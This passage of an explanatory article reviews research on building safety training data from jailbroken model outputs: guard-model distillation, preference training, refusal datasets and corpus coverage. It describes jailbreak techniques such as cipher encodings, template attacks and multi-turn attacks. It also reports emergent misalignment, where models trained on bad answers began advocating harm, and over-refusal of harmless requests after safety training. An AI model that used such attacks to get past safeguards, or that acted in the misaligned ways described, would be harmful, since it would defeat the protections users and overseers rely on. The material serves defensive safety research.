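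The second term measures how far the student's prediction *q* is from the label *c*. It is the binary cross-entropy (BCE), −[*c* log *q* + (1 − *c*) log(1 − *q*)], which approaches zero as the student becomes confident in the right label. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Lee and colleagues used 0.5.

In an invented example, the teacher gives a harmful request a score of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6. The first term is 0.23 and the second is 0.51, so the loss is 0.37. If the student's score rises to 0.9, the first term falls to zero and the loss falls to 0.05. The label still pushes the student's score slightly above the teacher's.

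Lee and colleagues got the best results by rounding the teacher's probability to 0 or 1. This makes the two loss terms identical for the new examples, since the teacher also supplied their labels. For examples from WildGuardMix, the label comes from the original dataset and may differ from the teacher's rounded value. If it does, the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.5, which trains the student to favour neither label.

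### What the new requests improved

Lee and colleagues tested the student on four benchmarks and averaged the results over three training runs. With the new data, its average F1 rose from 0.727 to 0.736 and its average AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.836.

Both measures combine precision and recall, this time for the items the classifier flags instead of the answers a judge keeps. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

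calculated at one threshold for flagging. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, covers all thresholds. As the threshold falls, the classifier catches more harmful items but usually raises more false alarms, and AUPRC is high if precision stays high throughout.

A classifier can therefore have an excellent AUPRC and a poor F1. If it gives every harmful request a score of 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, it separates them perfectly but flags none of the harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5. This probably explains why AUPRC rose much more than F1. The new data improved the student's ranking of requests, but F1 at a single fixed threshold reflected only part of that improvement. A developer could benefit more from the better ranking by choosing the threshold on separate validation data.

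The F1 gain of 0.008 is also too small to be sure of, because it is about the same as the standard deviation between training runs. The AUPRC gain of 0.040 is around seven times the standard deviation.

Nearly all of that gain comes from two benchmarks that contain requests without answers. AUPRC rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. It barely changed on HarmBench and fell slightly on WildGuardMix, the two benchmarks that also contain answers. This makes sense, since the jailbroken model contributed new requests and other models wrote the answers.

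When Lee and colleagues removed the blank answers, AUPRC dropped to 0.763, below the result with no new data. Training on many request–answer pairs did not prepare the classifier to judge requests alone, so training rows need to match the task it will perform.

The experiment also compared different sources of new data:

| Source of the additional data | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
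| None | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Random word changes to existing examples | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| A small model trained to write harmful requests | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 0.735 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.735 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.734 | 0.821 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to comply | 0.739 | 0.821 |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 0.736 | 0.836 |

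Random word changes, which require neither a jailbreak nor a language model, produced half the AUPRC gain but reduced F1. Jailbroken requests did better on both measures, though the comparison suggests that part of their benefit comes from training on more varied text.

The choice of language model had little effect on F1. Gemma had a clearer lead in AUPRC, mostly because of its results on ToxicChat. Gemma was the smallest of the six models, so the source model evidently does not need to be large to write useful requests. The experiment also gives no strong reason to prefer a jailbroken assistant in general, since the base model and the Llama-2 model fine-tuned to comply performed about as well as the other jailbroken assistants.

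AUPRC increased as the number of new requests rose from 20,000 to 100,000, but the gains were smaller at the upper end. Lee and colleagues suspect that repetition among the requests limited the gains, because the source model writes each request without seeing the ones it has already written. Even so, automatic grouping of similar requests produced 332 clusters in the combined data, compared with 65 in the original.

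Running the student model on the WildGuardMix test set cost 26% as much as running Llama-Guard-3 and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 28.8.

### Training against a new attack

Lee and colleagues report that both the student and Llama-Guard-3 detected several well-known jailbreaks effectively. Both failed on CipherChat, an attack that disguises text as character codes, scoring an AUPRC below 0.5. The team then trained both models further on a CipherChat dataset, mixing in ordinary WildGuardMix examples so that the models would not lose what they had learned earlier.

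The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Training it took about half as long as training Llama-Guard-3, which still performed poorly on the encoded text. This is encouraging for anyone who needs to update a guard model quickly after discovering an attack. But the CipherChat dataset has only 25 pairs, all using the same encoding, so the results don't show that the classifier would recognise a different code.

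### How the teacher's mistakes reach the student

If Llama-Guard-3 wrongly marks a type of harmful request as safe, a student model trained on its labels learns the same mistake from all the new examples of that type. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically for labels from language models. A student trained on the teacher's single best guess predicts correctly only under the same limit on label errors as the teacher.

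Adding more examples does not necessarily make up for labelling errors. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) finds that a language model's errors follow relationships between the classes. The model repeatedly confuses particular classes, and a student model trained on its labels can learn to confuse them too.

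Cruz Filho and colleagues found two blind spots in the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 when they used it to label about 97,000 requests. It often missed personal information, even in a dataset made up entirely of invented personal details. It also marked some requests as safe in collections where every request was harmful. The team added the missing label to 1,711 rows of the personal-details dataset. In the harmful collections, they used a second model and the original labels to correct about 150 rows, and deleted 90 they could not resolve.

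These corrections made no clear difference to the scores of a small test classifier, perhaps because they affected less than 3% of the training data. The students still tended to be weak where the teacher was weak. The teacher's F1 was 0.78 on physical harm and 0.38 on non-violent crime, while a half-billion-parameter student scored 0.70 and 0.35. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the shared weakness mainly to unclear category definitions, which would affect any model, so inherited errors may explain only part of it.

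A student model does not inherit all of its teacher's errors, and training it on labels from another source as well can reduce them further. HarmAug's student had a higher average F1 and AUPRC than its teacher, Llama-Guard-3, probably in part because it also trained on WildGuardMix's own labels.

The test data must also be independent. Cruz Filho and colleagues never let the teacher label their test set, because the scores would then have measured agreement with it, and a student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would have scored perfectly.

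### Guard models in 2026

The best guard models now detect most harmful text in standard tests, but performance varies widely. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models in English and Chinese. The average F1 score was 75.8 out of 100 for requests, 70.5 for final answers and 66.3 for the reasoning that some models write before answering.

PolyGuard-8B scored highest on requests, at 91.2. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on answers, at 86.1, and on reasoning, at 84.3, but it missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. With that rate of false alarms, a service with mostly harmless traffic could not use it to block answers automatically. The scores also depend partly on agreement with other AI systems, because three language models voted on the labels and people reviewed only the examples where the models gave no usable evidence.

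The original WildGuard model still performs well on requests, scoring 86.4, but scores only 59.6 on reasoning. It was trained on requests and final answers, whereas a reasoning model can describe a dangerous method in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. To get enough examples of unsafe reasoning, Wu and colleagues used two ordinary models and versions of them edited to suppress refusals. Someone building a new corpus from a jailbroken reasoning model would need to save and label its reasoning separately from its answer.

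Encoded text remains a serious weakness for guard models two years after HarmAug. On attacks using simple ciphers and similar encodings, F1 for answers fell to 35.2 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 29.9 for PolyGuard-8B.

Training a guard model on the categories a service uses can improve it considerably. Mo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-4B from 77.0% to 89.2% by fine-tuning it on their dataset, but its performance fell sharply on data from sources left out of training.

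Guard models are also used for more than ordinary chat. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues compared their model with AgentDoG, which checks records of AI agents using tools, and with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which look for violations of a stated policy. Harmful chat answers are only one kind of useful training example for these guard models. An agent that deletes a user's emails without permission may never write a harmful sentence, so the training row has to include what the agent did and what it was allowed to do.

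## Training assistants to refuse

Because assistants write text, while guard models only label it, the same harmful answer can teach an assistant to refuse or to comply, depending on the answer's role in the training data.

### What happens to a jailbroken answer

After a jailbroken model writes the fraudulent bank email, a developer can use the email only as evidence that the attack prompt works, then discard it and train the assistant to answer that prompt with a refusal. This is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a chosen response, in this case the refusal.

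In preference training, the developer uses the email as the rejected response in a pair. The developer can also use the email to study what happens inside the model when it writes something harmful, and train the model to disrupt that process.

None of these methods uses the email as a training target. If a mistake in the data makes the email a target, the assistant learns to write fraudulent emails and may also behave worse in unrelated areas.

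### How SimPO learns from a pair

Chae and colleagues used a form of preference training called SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It scores an answer by its average log-probability. For a request *x* and an answer *y* with |*y*| tokens, this is

*a*(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The loss for one pair is

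−log σ(β·*a*(refusal) − β·*a*(harmful answer) − γ).

The constant β sets the weight given to the difference between the two scores, and γ is the margin by which the refusal's score must exceed the other.

Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1, and the refusal starts with an average log-probability of −0.8 and the harmful answer with −0.5. The model then gives a typical token a probability of about 45% in the refusal and about 61% in the harmful answer. The expression in brackets is −1.6 + 1.0 − 1 = −1.6, and the loss is 1.78.

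If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −2.0, the expression becomes −0.6 + 4.0 − 1 = 2.4 and the loss falls to 0.09. The pressure to separate the answers further is then a tenth as strong. This weakening is useful because, as Bhardwaj and Poria found, pushing a model too hard away from harmful text can stop it from producing text at all.

Averaging log-probability over tokens matters because refusals are short. A ten-token refusal at −0.8 per token totals −8, while a 245-token harmful answer at −0.5 per token totals −122.5. If the loss used these totals, the refusal would already appear far more probable, and training on the pair would barely change the model.

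An older and widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), scores each answer by how much its probability has changed relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. The refusal can therefore score higher than the harmful answer and still be less probable. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO compares the answers' average log-probabilities directly and needs no reference copy, which saves memory.

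Meng and colleagues found that increasing the margin improved the quality of a model's answers up to a point, then reduced it. They recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

### "From Threat to Tool"

Chae and colleagues drew 2,000 harmful prompts at random from Anthropic's public safety dataset. They recorded the model's ordinary answer to each one, then had the same model answer again under an attack they had developed. The attack detects signs that the model is about to refuse and inserts text that steers it towards complying. A safety classifier checked both answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if the ordinary answer was safe and the jailbroken one was unsafe.

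The researchers used SimPO to train two models on the resulting pairs: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Alpaca, another small open model. Each run made two passes through the data on a single graphics card. They set β to 2.5 and γ to 0.5 for Mistral, and β to 0.5 and γ to 0.05 for Alpaca.

They also trained the models on data from other attacks. GPTFuzzer puts the request into a ready-made template, Emulated Disalignment uses an aligned model together with an unaligned one, and a method called Refusal alters the model's internal activations. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across four sets of test requests.

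| Source of the rejected answers | Alpaca | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.1% | 35.4% |
| New attack from Chae and colleagues | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| GPTFuzzer | 31.4% | 18.7% |
| Emulated Disalignment | 10.5% | 41.2% |
| Refusal | 12.2% | Not available |

(Three of these averages, 37.1%, 10.5% and 41.2%, are about half a point lower than the paper's individual test scores imply.)

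The improvement carried over to requests from other sources. Alpaca's rate of harmful answers fell from 52% to 15% on JailbreakBench and from 54% to 8% on AdvBench, although all its training prompts came from Anthropic's dataset. Scores on three general benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, school science and physical reasoning, changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Those benchmarks don't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests. This is a concern because every training pair favours a refusal and none contains a harmless request. The safety tests also presented harmful requests without an attack, so the results don't show that the trained models could resist the jailbreak used to create their data.

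The researchers also didn't train a model on the refusals alone. Some of the improvement might have come without any harmful answers, and the comparison between attacks can't show how much.

The choice of models is another limitation. No model in the study has more than eight billion parameters, and Chae and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B out of the training experiments because the two models were already too well aligned to benefit much. But it is hardest to get harmful answers from those two models without a jailbreak. Mistral could have supplied many rejected answers without one.

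### Why the choice of attack matters

The 41.2% result shows that preference training on jailbroken answers can make a model less safe. Emulated Disalignment often produced empty, truncated or irrelevant answers. One likely explanation is that Mistral learned to avoid broken text instead of harmful text, since a model learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair.

The classifier check should have removed many of the broken answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. The same attack also gave good results for Alpaca. A developer can't assume that an attack suitable for one model will produce useful data from another.

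For Mistral, the value of the data roughly followed the attack's success rate. GPTFuzzer and the new attack got harmful answers to about 59% and 60% of requests, and their data led to similar final results, 18.7% and 16.9%. Emulated Disalignment got harmful answers to only 29%, barely more than the 27% Mistral gave without an attack. Three attacks on one model are too few to establish a rule, but checking the success rate on a small sample takes far fewer resources than a training run.

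A high success rate isn't enough if the answers share an obvious style. GPTFuzzer's outputs are often theatrical, and the new attack leaves its inserted phrase in the rejected answer, so a model might learn to avoid the theatrical style or the phrase.

### Training on attack prompts with safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals leaves out the harmful answers, so their poor quality doesn't matter. The largest well-documented dataset for this is WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which contains 262,000 prompts and answers.

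The researchers had GPT-4 write 50,050 direct harmful requests and the same number of harmless requests that resembled them. They then used GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, to disguise both kinds. After filters removed attack prompts that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent, the dataset contained 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the direct harmful requests, which it refused, and used its refusals as the answers to the disguised versions. This step didn't require a jailbroken model, because an ordinary chatbot will readily refuse an openly harmful request.

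To test the data, the researchers combined 50,000 examples of each kind with 300,000 examples of general instruction-following, from which they had removed refusals. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on this mixture, then repeated the training with parts of the safety data left out.

| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
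|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of WildJailbreak data | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. It had apparently learned to refuse any disguised request. Researchers who collect only successful jailbreaks and pair them with refusals can expect the same result.

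Training a model to refuse direct harmful requests hardly helped it refuse disguised ones, and a model trained only on disguised requests still answered a fifth of the direct ones. A dataset of attack prompts therefore needs to include the direct versions of the same requests.

The 1.7% figure comes from test prompts made by the same method as the training data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by internet users, the model trained on all four kinds still answered 14.0%, down from 66.0% with no safety data. This second result is probably a better guide to how the training would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

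The model lost little general ability. Its score rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10 on one conversation benchmark and fell from 75.9% to 74.6% on another.

The older public datasets did poorly, and *WildTeaming at Scale* offers a plausible reason. Some of them consist of preference pairs, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. A weak refusal can be the preferred answer and still be a bad target for supervised fine-tuning.

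Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones made the model much safer. It took up to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples to get more than 95% of its responses right, counting both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Some attacks lead up to a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. The attacker's next message depends on the model's last reply, so a jailbroken source model is more useful here, even to a developer who plans to discard its harmful answers.

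In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used several language models to automate multi-turn jailbreaks. One plans the conversation, another writes the messages, and a verifier scores how far each reply complies. They used this system to build XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals.

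They fine-tuned two small models on 14,000 of the conversations, mixed with general training data. Their own attack succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B 79.2% of the time when the model was trained on general data alone, and 40.9% of the time when the conversations were added. This training also lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 70% to 63%.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to interpret. In its text, *X-Teaming* reports an attack success rate of 22.6% after training, but its table reports 52.2% for a test with a larger attack budget. The rate for the model trained on general data was 80.5%, apparently without the larger budget, so only the 22.6% figure might be a fair comparison.

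Rahman and colleagues also tested an older dataset made with a single attack method, ActorAttack. Training Qwen on it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 79.2% to 77.4%. Training on XGuard-Train left ActorAttack's success rate higher, at 18.2%, but reduced X-Teaming's much more. Each dataset helped most against the attack that had supplied its data.

An outside test found that training on XGuard-Train also helps protect a model against other attacks, but many still succeed. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*, ran seven multi-turn attacks against a model trained on it. The attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained model also fully complied with 87.5% of harmless but sensitive requests,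 down from 93.0%.

The training data contains 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Each conversation was split so that the model practised responding at every turn, and a refusal replaced the original reply only where the conversation had become clearly harmful. The model also learned to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intentions before replying.

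After a round of reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time and the model complied with 93.3% of the harmless requests. The two attack methods absent from its training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it's impossible to tell how much of it comes from the broader data and how much from the added reasoning.

### Training a model to match its own refusals

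A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version can already give the right response. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the model's refusals of plain requests as training data for the disguised versions, so they didn't have to write any new refusals.

In one study, researchers took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, generated several versions of each that were disguised to jailbreak the model, and kept the cases in which the model refused the original but answered the disguised version. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to respond to the disguised version with the refusal it had given to the original. They used the jailbroken answers only to identify which prompts to include.

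They compared this with several alternatives. One was DPO, with the model's refusal as the preferred answer and its jailbroken answer as the rejected one. Another used refusals from an older model. In activation training, they trained the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to match those on the original, without training on any answer. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off:

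| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| The model's own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| An older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Activation training | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

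Training on the model's own refusals nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding some would reduce these refusals, and the results from *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest that they are right.

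This experiment is also the best available test of whether the harmful answers are worth keeping as training data. DPO used the same kind of refusals as the first method but added the jailbroken answers. The two methods made Gemini about equally safe. DPO made the two largest open models in the study, with 27 billion parameters each, somewhat safer than the first method did. Attacks on ClearHarm succeeded 1.8% of the time instead of 3.5% on one, and 5.6% instead of 11.0% on the other.

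But all five models answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts when trained with DPO. The test has only 105 of these prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the newer 27-billion-parameter model answered 76.2% with DPO and 89.4% without it. Training with harmful answers seems to make refusals stronger but less selective. A developer who can get good refusals and plenty of harmless examples may gain little from collecting harmful answers as well.

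Training on harmful answers alone works worse than pairing them with preferred answers. Irpan and colleagues also tried a method that only lowers the probability of harmful answers, and couldn't get good results even after extensive tuning.

### Refusals from an older model

Developers often reuse safety data from one generation of models to the next. The refusals in that data may reflect an outdated policy, and if a weaker model wrote them, the new model may also learn the weaker model's flaws. Training the new model on its own refusals avoids both problems, provided it already refuses the plain requests properly.

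To measure the effect of weaker refusals, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Gemma 3 models on answers from Gemma 2. For Gemini, the older model's refusals stopped fewer attacks but caused fewer needless refusals on both tests, though the difference was clear only on the WildJailbreak prompts. But for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Gemma 2's refusals reduced attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for the model's own refusals.

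Results were more consistent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. All three models scored 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower after training on older refusals than after training on their own refusals, though each difference is small enough to be uncertain.

A bigger gap between model generations can reduce capabilities much more. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

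GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers in WildJailbreak. Anyone using that dataset with a current model should probably keep the prompts and generate new answers.

### Disrupting harmful answers from inside

Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attack that gets past the first few words may succeed even when the model has learned to refuse the request. Chae and colleagues' method takes advantage of this by intervening after the model has started to write.

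Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, interrupt a harmful answer as the model produces it. According to Irpan and colleagues, developers fine-tune the model on curated sets of harmful and harmless text to redirect the internal activations associated with harmful text. The model then fails to continue the harmful answer, regardless of the prompt. Developers need harmful completions to identify which activations to redirect, and harmless text to identify which to preserve.

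Another approach from the same year inserts a refusal at a random point in a harmful answer, which trains the model to stop partway through. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining this with their own method, using the start of the model's jailbroken answer as context and its normal refusal as the training target. They haven't tested the combination, but it would give developers a reason to save jailbroken answers that they now discard.

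### When harmful answers become targets by mistake

All these methods depend on keeping harmful answers out of the target position. A software error or deliberate tampering could swap the chosen and rejected replies in a preference pair. In a dataset like XGuard-Train, a judge with low recall could leave a harmful reply where a refusal should be.

The damage may extend beyond the subject of the misplaced answers. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to advocate harm to humans, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

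These experiments mostly used bad answers to ordinary questions. A jailbreak corpus contains answers to requests that the model should refuse, and training on those answers might have a different effect. Still, a developer has good reason to search for misplaced answers, and the obvious response to finding one is to delete it.

To test whether deletion works, Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations, then asked it 56 unrelated questions, 20 times each. Across three training runs, an average of 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Epifano then repeated the training after either deleting some of the bad answers or replacing them with correct ones.

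| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. Even deleting half of the bad answers hardly helped, while correcting those same answers halved the problem. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them didn't help, so the benefit appears to come from the correct content.

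Some of that benefit doesn't depend on the original questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction.

Correcting bad examples is convenient in refusal training because the correction is often already available. If the responses in a preference pair are reversed, the developer can swap them back, and a harmful reply in a conversation can be replaced with a refusal. But bad advice made up half of the training data in this experiment, far more than a carefully checked corpus should contain, so a few bad answers could have a much smaller effect.

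However, the number of misplaced answers poorly predicts the damage they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% subset of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced a rate of 20%.

Developers may be able to repair a model after training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as easy to reverse with a small amount of well-behaved data. Epifano found that a short round of training on corrected medical answers reduced the misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of general conversation did. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well, so a developer might not need to find every bad example. But Epifano also cites work from 2026 in which apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for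 response length.

A standard safety test may not show whether a model needed repair or whether the repair worked. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. All the harmful recipes were for fish, and none of the harmless ones were. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes. These answers became more common as the share of harmful recipes rose.

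A safety corpus could create the same pattern if its misplaced answers all followed one style of attack prompt. The developer would need to test the model with prompts in that style, including some on unrelated topics.

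## What the corpus covers and what it misses

A corpus can prepare a model badly even if every answer in it is sorted correctly, because it may lack whole subjects, languages or kinds of attack. Jailbreaking makes some of these gaps likely, since a source model produces the smallest amount of harmful text on the subjects where its safeguards are strongest.

### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is how many of the harms, languages, formats and attack styles that come up in a model's use are included in the corpus. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. A corpus of 10,000 fraud emails, each with its own story and vocabulary, would be diverse but have poor coverage. A corpus with 100 examples in each of 50 categories, all written from one template, would have good coverage but little diversity.

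To measure coverage, researchers usually divide harms into categories and count the examples in each. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that can read images, has ten main categories and 55 subcategories. Its developers added one of the ten, child safety, after finding that existing work left it out. Counting examples in the existing categories would not have exposed that gap.

Datasets also use different taxonomies. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 20 datasets. One sorts text into hateful, abusive and neutral, while another uses derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. Adding up the counts from those two would require relabelling the text.

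Embeddings avoid the need for a shared list. An embedding model turns each text into a row of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and an algorithm then groups the texts whose numbers are close. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to five public safety datasets and found six main groups of harms. One dataset concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix leaned towards self-harm despite its 13 risk categories. The groups overlapped a good deal, so the boundaries between them are approximate.

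Researchers can also measure diversity with embeddings. They take the cosine similarity of each pair of texts (which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction), subtract it from 1, and average the results.

Other measures are based on wording. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct sequences of *n* words divided by the total number of sequences. "The bank closed my account" and "the bank closed my branch" contain eight two-word sequences in total, five of them distinct, so they score 5/8, or 0.625. The compression ratio measures how much a program such as gzip shrinks the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. If the ratio is original size over compressed size, a high value means a repetitive corpus, but *SPA* (2026) defines it so that a low value does. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

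Both measures depend on length, so researchers often cut the texts to a similar length first. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of long word sequences, and Self-BLEU (how much each text overlaps with the others) together, because they give fairly independent information.

A corpus can look varied on one measure and less so on another. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and machine-written answers to ordinary questions on scales from 0 to 100, where higher means more diverse. The human answers scored 89.2 for wording and the machine-written ones 79.6, but the scores for meaning were closer, at 97.1 and 95.1. These measures don't show whether text is useful for training, and random words would score very well on most of them.

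### How attacks skew the corpus

Suppose a team sends a source model 1,000 seed requests about fraud and 1,000 about biological weapons. The attack works on 80% of the fraud requests and 8% of the weapons requests, and the judge keeps 90% of the harmful answers in each category. The corpus then contains 720 answers about fraud (91%) and 72 about weapons (9%).

In general, let *s* be a category's share of the seed requests, *a* the attack's success rate in that category, and *k* the share of harmful answers that the judge keeps. Out of *N* requests, the category contributes *N* · *s* · *a* · *k* answers. Dividing by the total for all categories gives its share of the corpus:

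*sak* / Σ *sak*.

When *s* and *k* are equal across categories, they cancel, and the success rates alone determine the shares.

The judge's mistakes can hide the shortage of weapons examples. If it also passes 10% of harmless answers as harmful, the weapons category gains 92 examples and the fraud category gains only 20. Weapons then appear to make up 18% of the corpus, but more than half of those examples are mislabelled.

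Sending ten times as many weapons requests would produce as many harmful answers as the fraud category has, but it would also produce 920 mislabelled ones, so the team would need a stricter judge. The extra answers would also come from exploiting the same weakness in the source model, and might resemble one another.

The success rate to use in the formula depends on which answers the team keeps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some papers count successful answers, while others count requests that yield at least one successful answer over several attempts. A team needs the first figure if it saves every harmful answer and the second if it saves one per request.

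Repeated jailbreak attempts fill some categories of the corpus much better than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated attacks in which individual attempts rarely worked in any domain. Repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios about cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, but in fewer than half of those about biology and chemistry.

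The difficulty of jailbreaking a closed frontier model can vary greatly by subject. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, needed about five hours to find a reusable jailbreak for biological misuse on one model and about ten minutes for other harms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes such gaps to where companies invest, since an extra monitoring model may guard only one category. These times don't measure success rates, but a team with one afternoon would collect plenty of text on other harms and perhaps none on biological misuse.

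Open models show a much milder effect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested eight open models on 24 requests in each of 11 harm categories, first without an attack and then under a range of attacks. Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 20.31% of requests for sexual content. A corpus of those answers would be about 1% violent crime and 17% sexual content. Under attack, the rates for the 11 categories ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%, and each category would make up 7% to 11% of a corpus of those answers.

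So jailbreaking these models would give a more balanced corpus than collecting their ordinary failures. The attacks helped most where the models had refused most often. The true imbalance may be somewhat larger, because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in a comparison with human labels, and false alarms in every category make the categories look alike. (The rate must have been lower in the benchmark as a whole, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack.)

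The formula also applies to attack styles. In the same benchmark, role-play and ready-made templates produced harmful answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding and other surface changes to the text. With equal numbers of attempts, role-play and templates would supply more than twice as many examples as encoding. Human attackers also favor some styles over others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the conversations used impersonation or fiction.

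A corpus of successful attacks will contain little encoded text, which is already hard for guard models to recognise. A team can include some of it by keeping attack prompts that failed. A disguised harmful request is still harmful when the source model refuses or can't decode it, so a guard model that screens requests should learn to flag it.

### Does diversity make a better classifier?

Deshpande and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. The method adds a fixed row of numbers, the steering vector *v*, to the activations *h*:

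*h* ← *h* + λ*v*.

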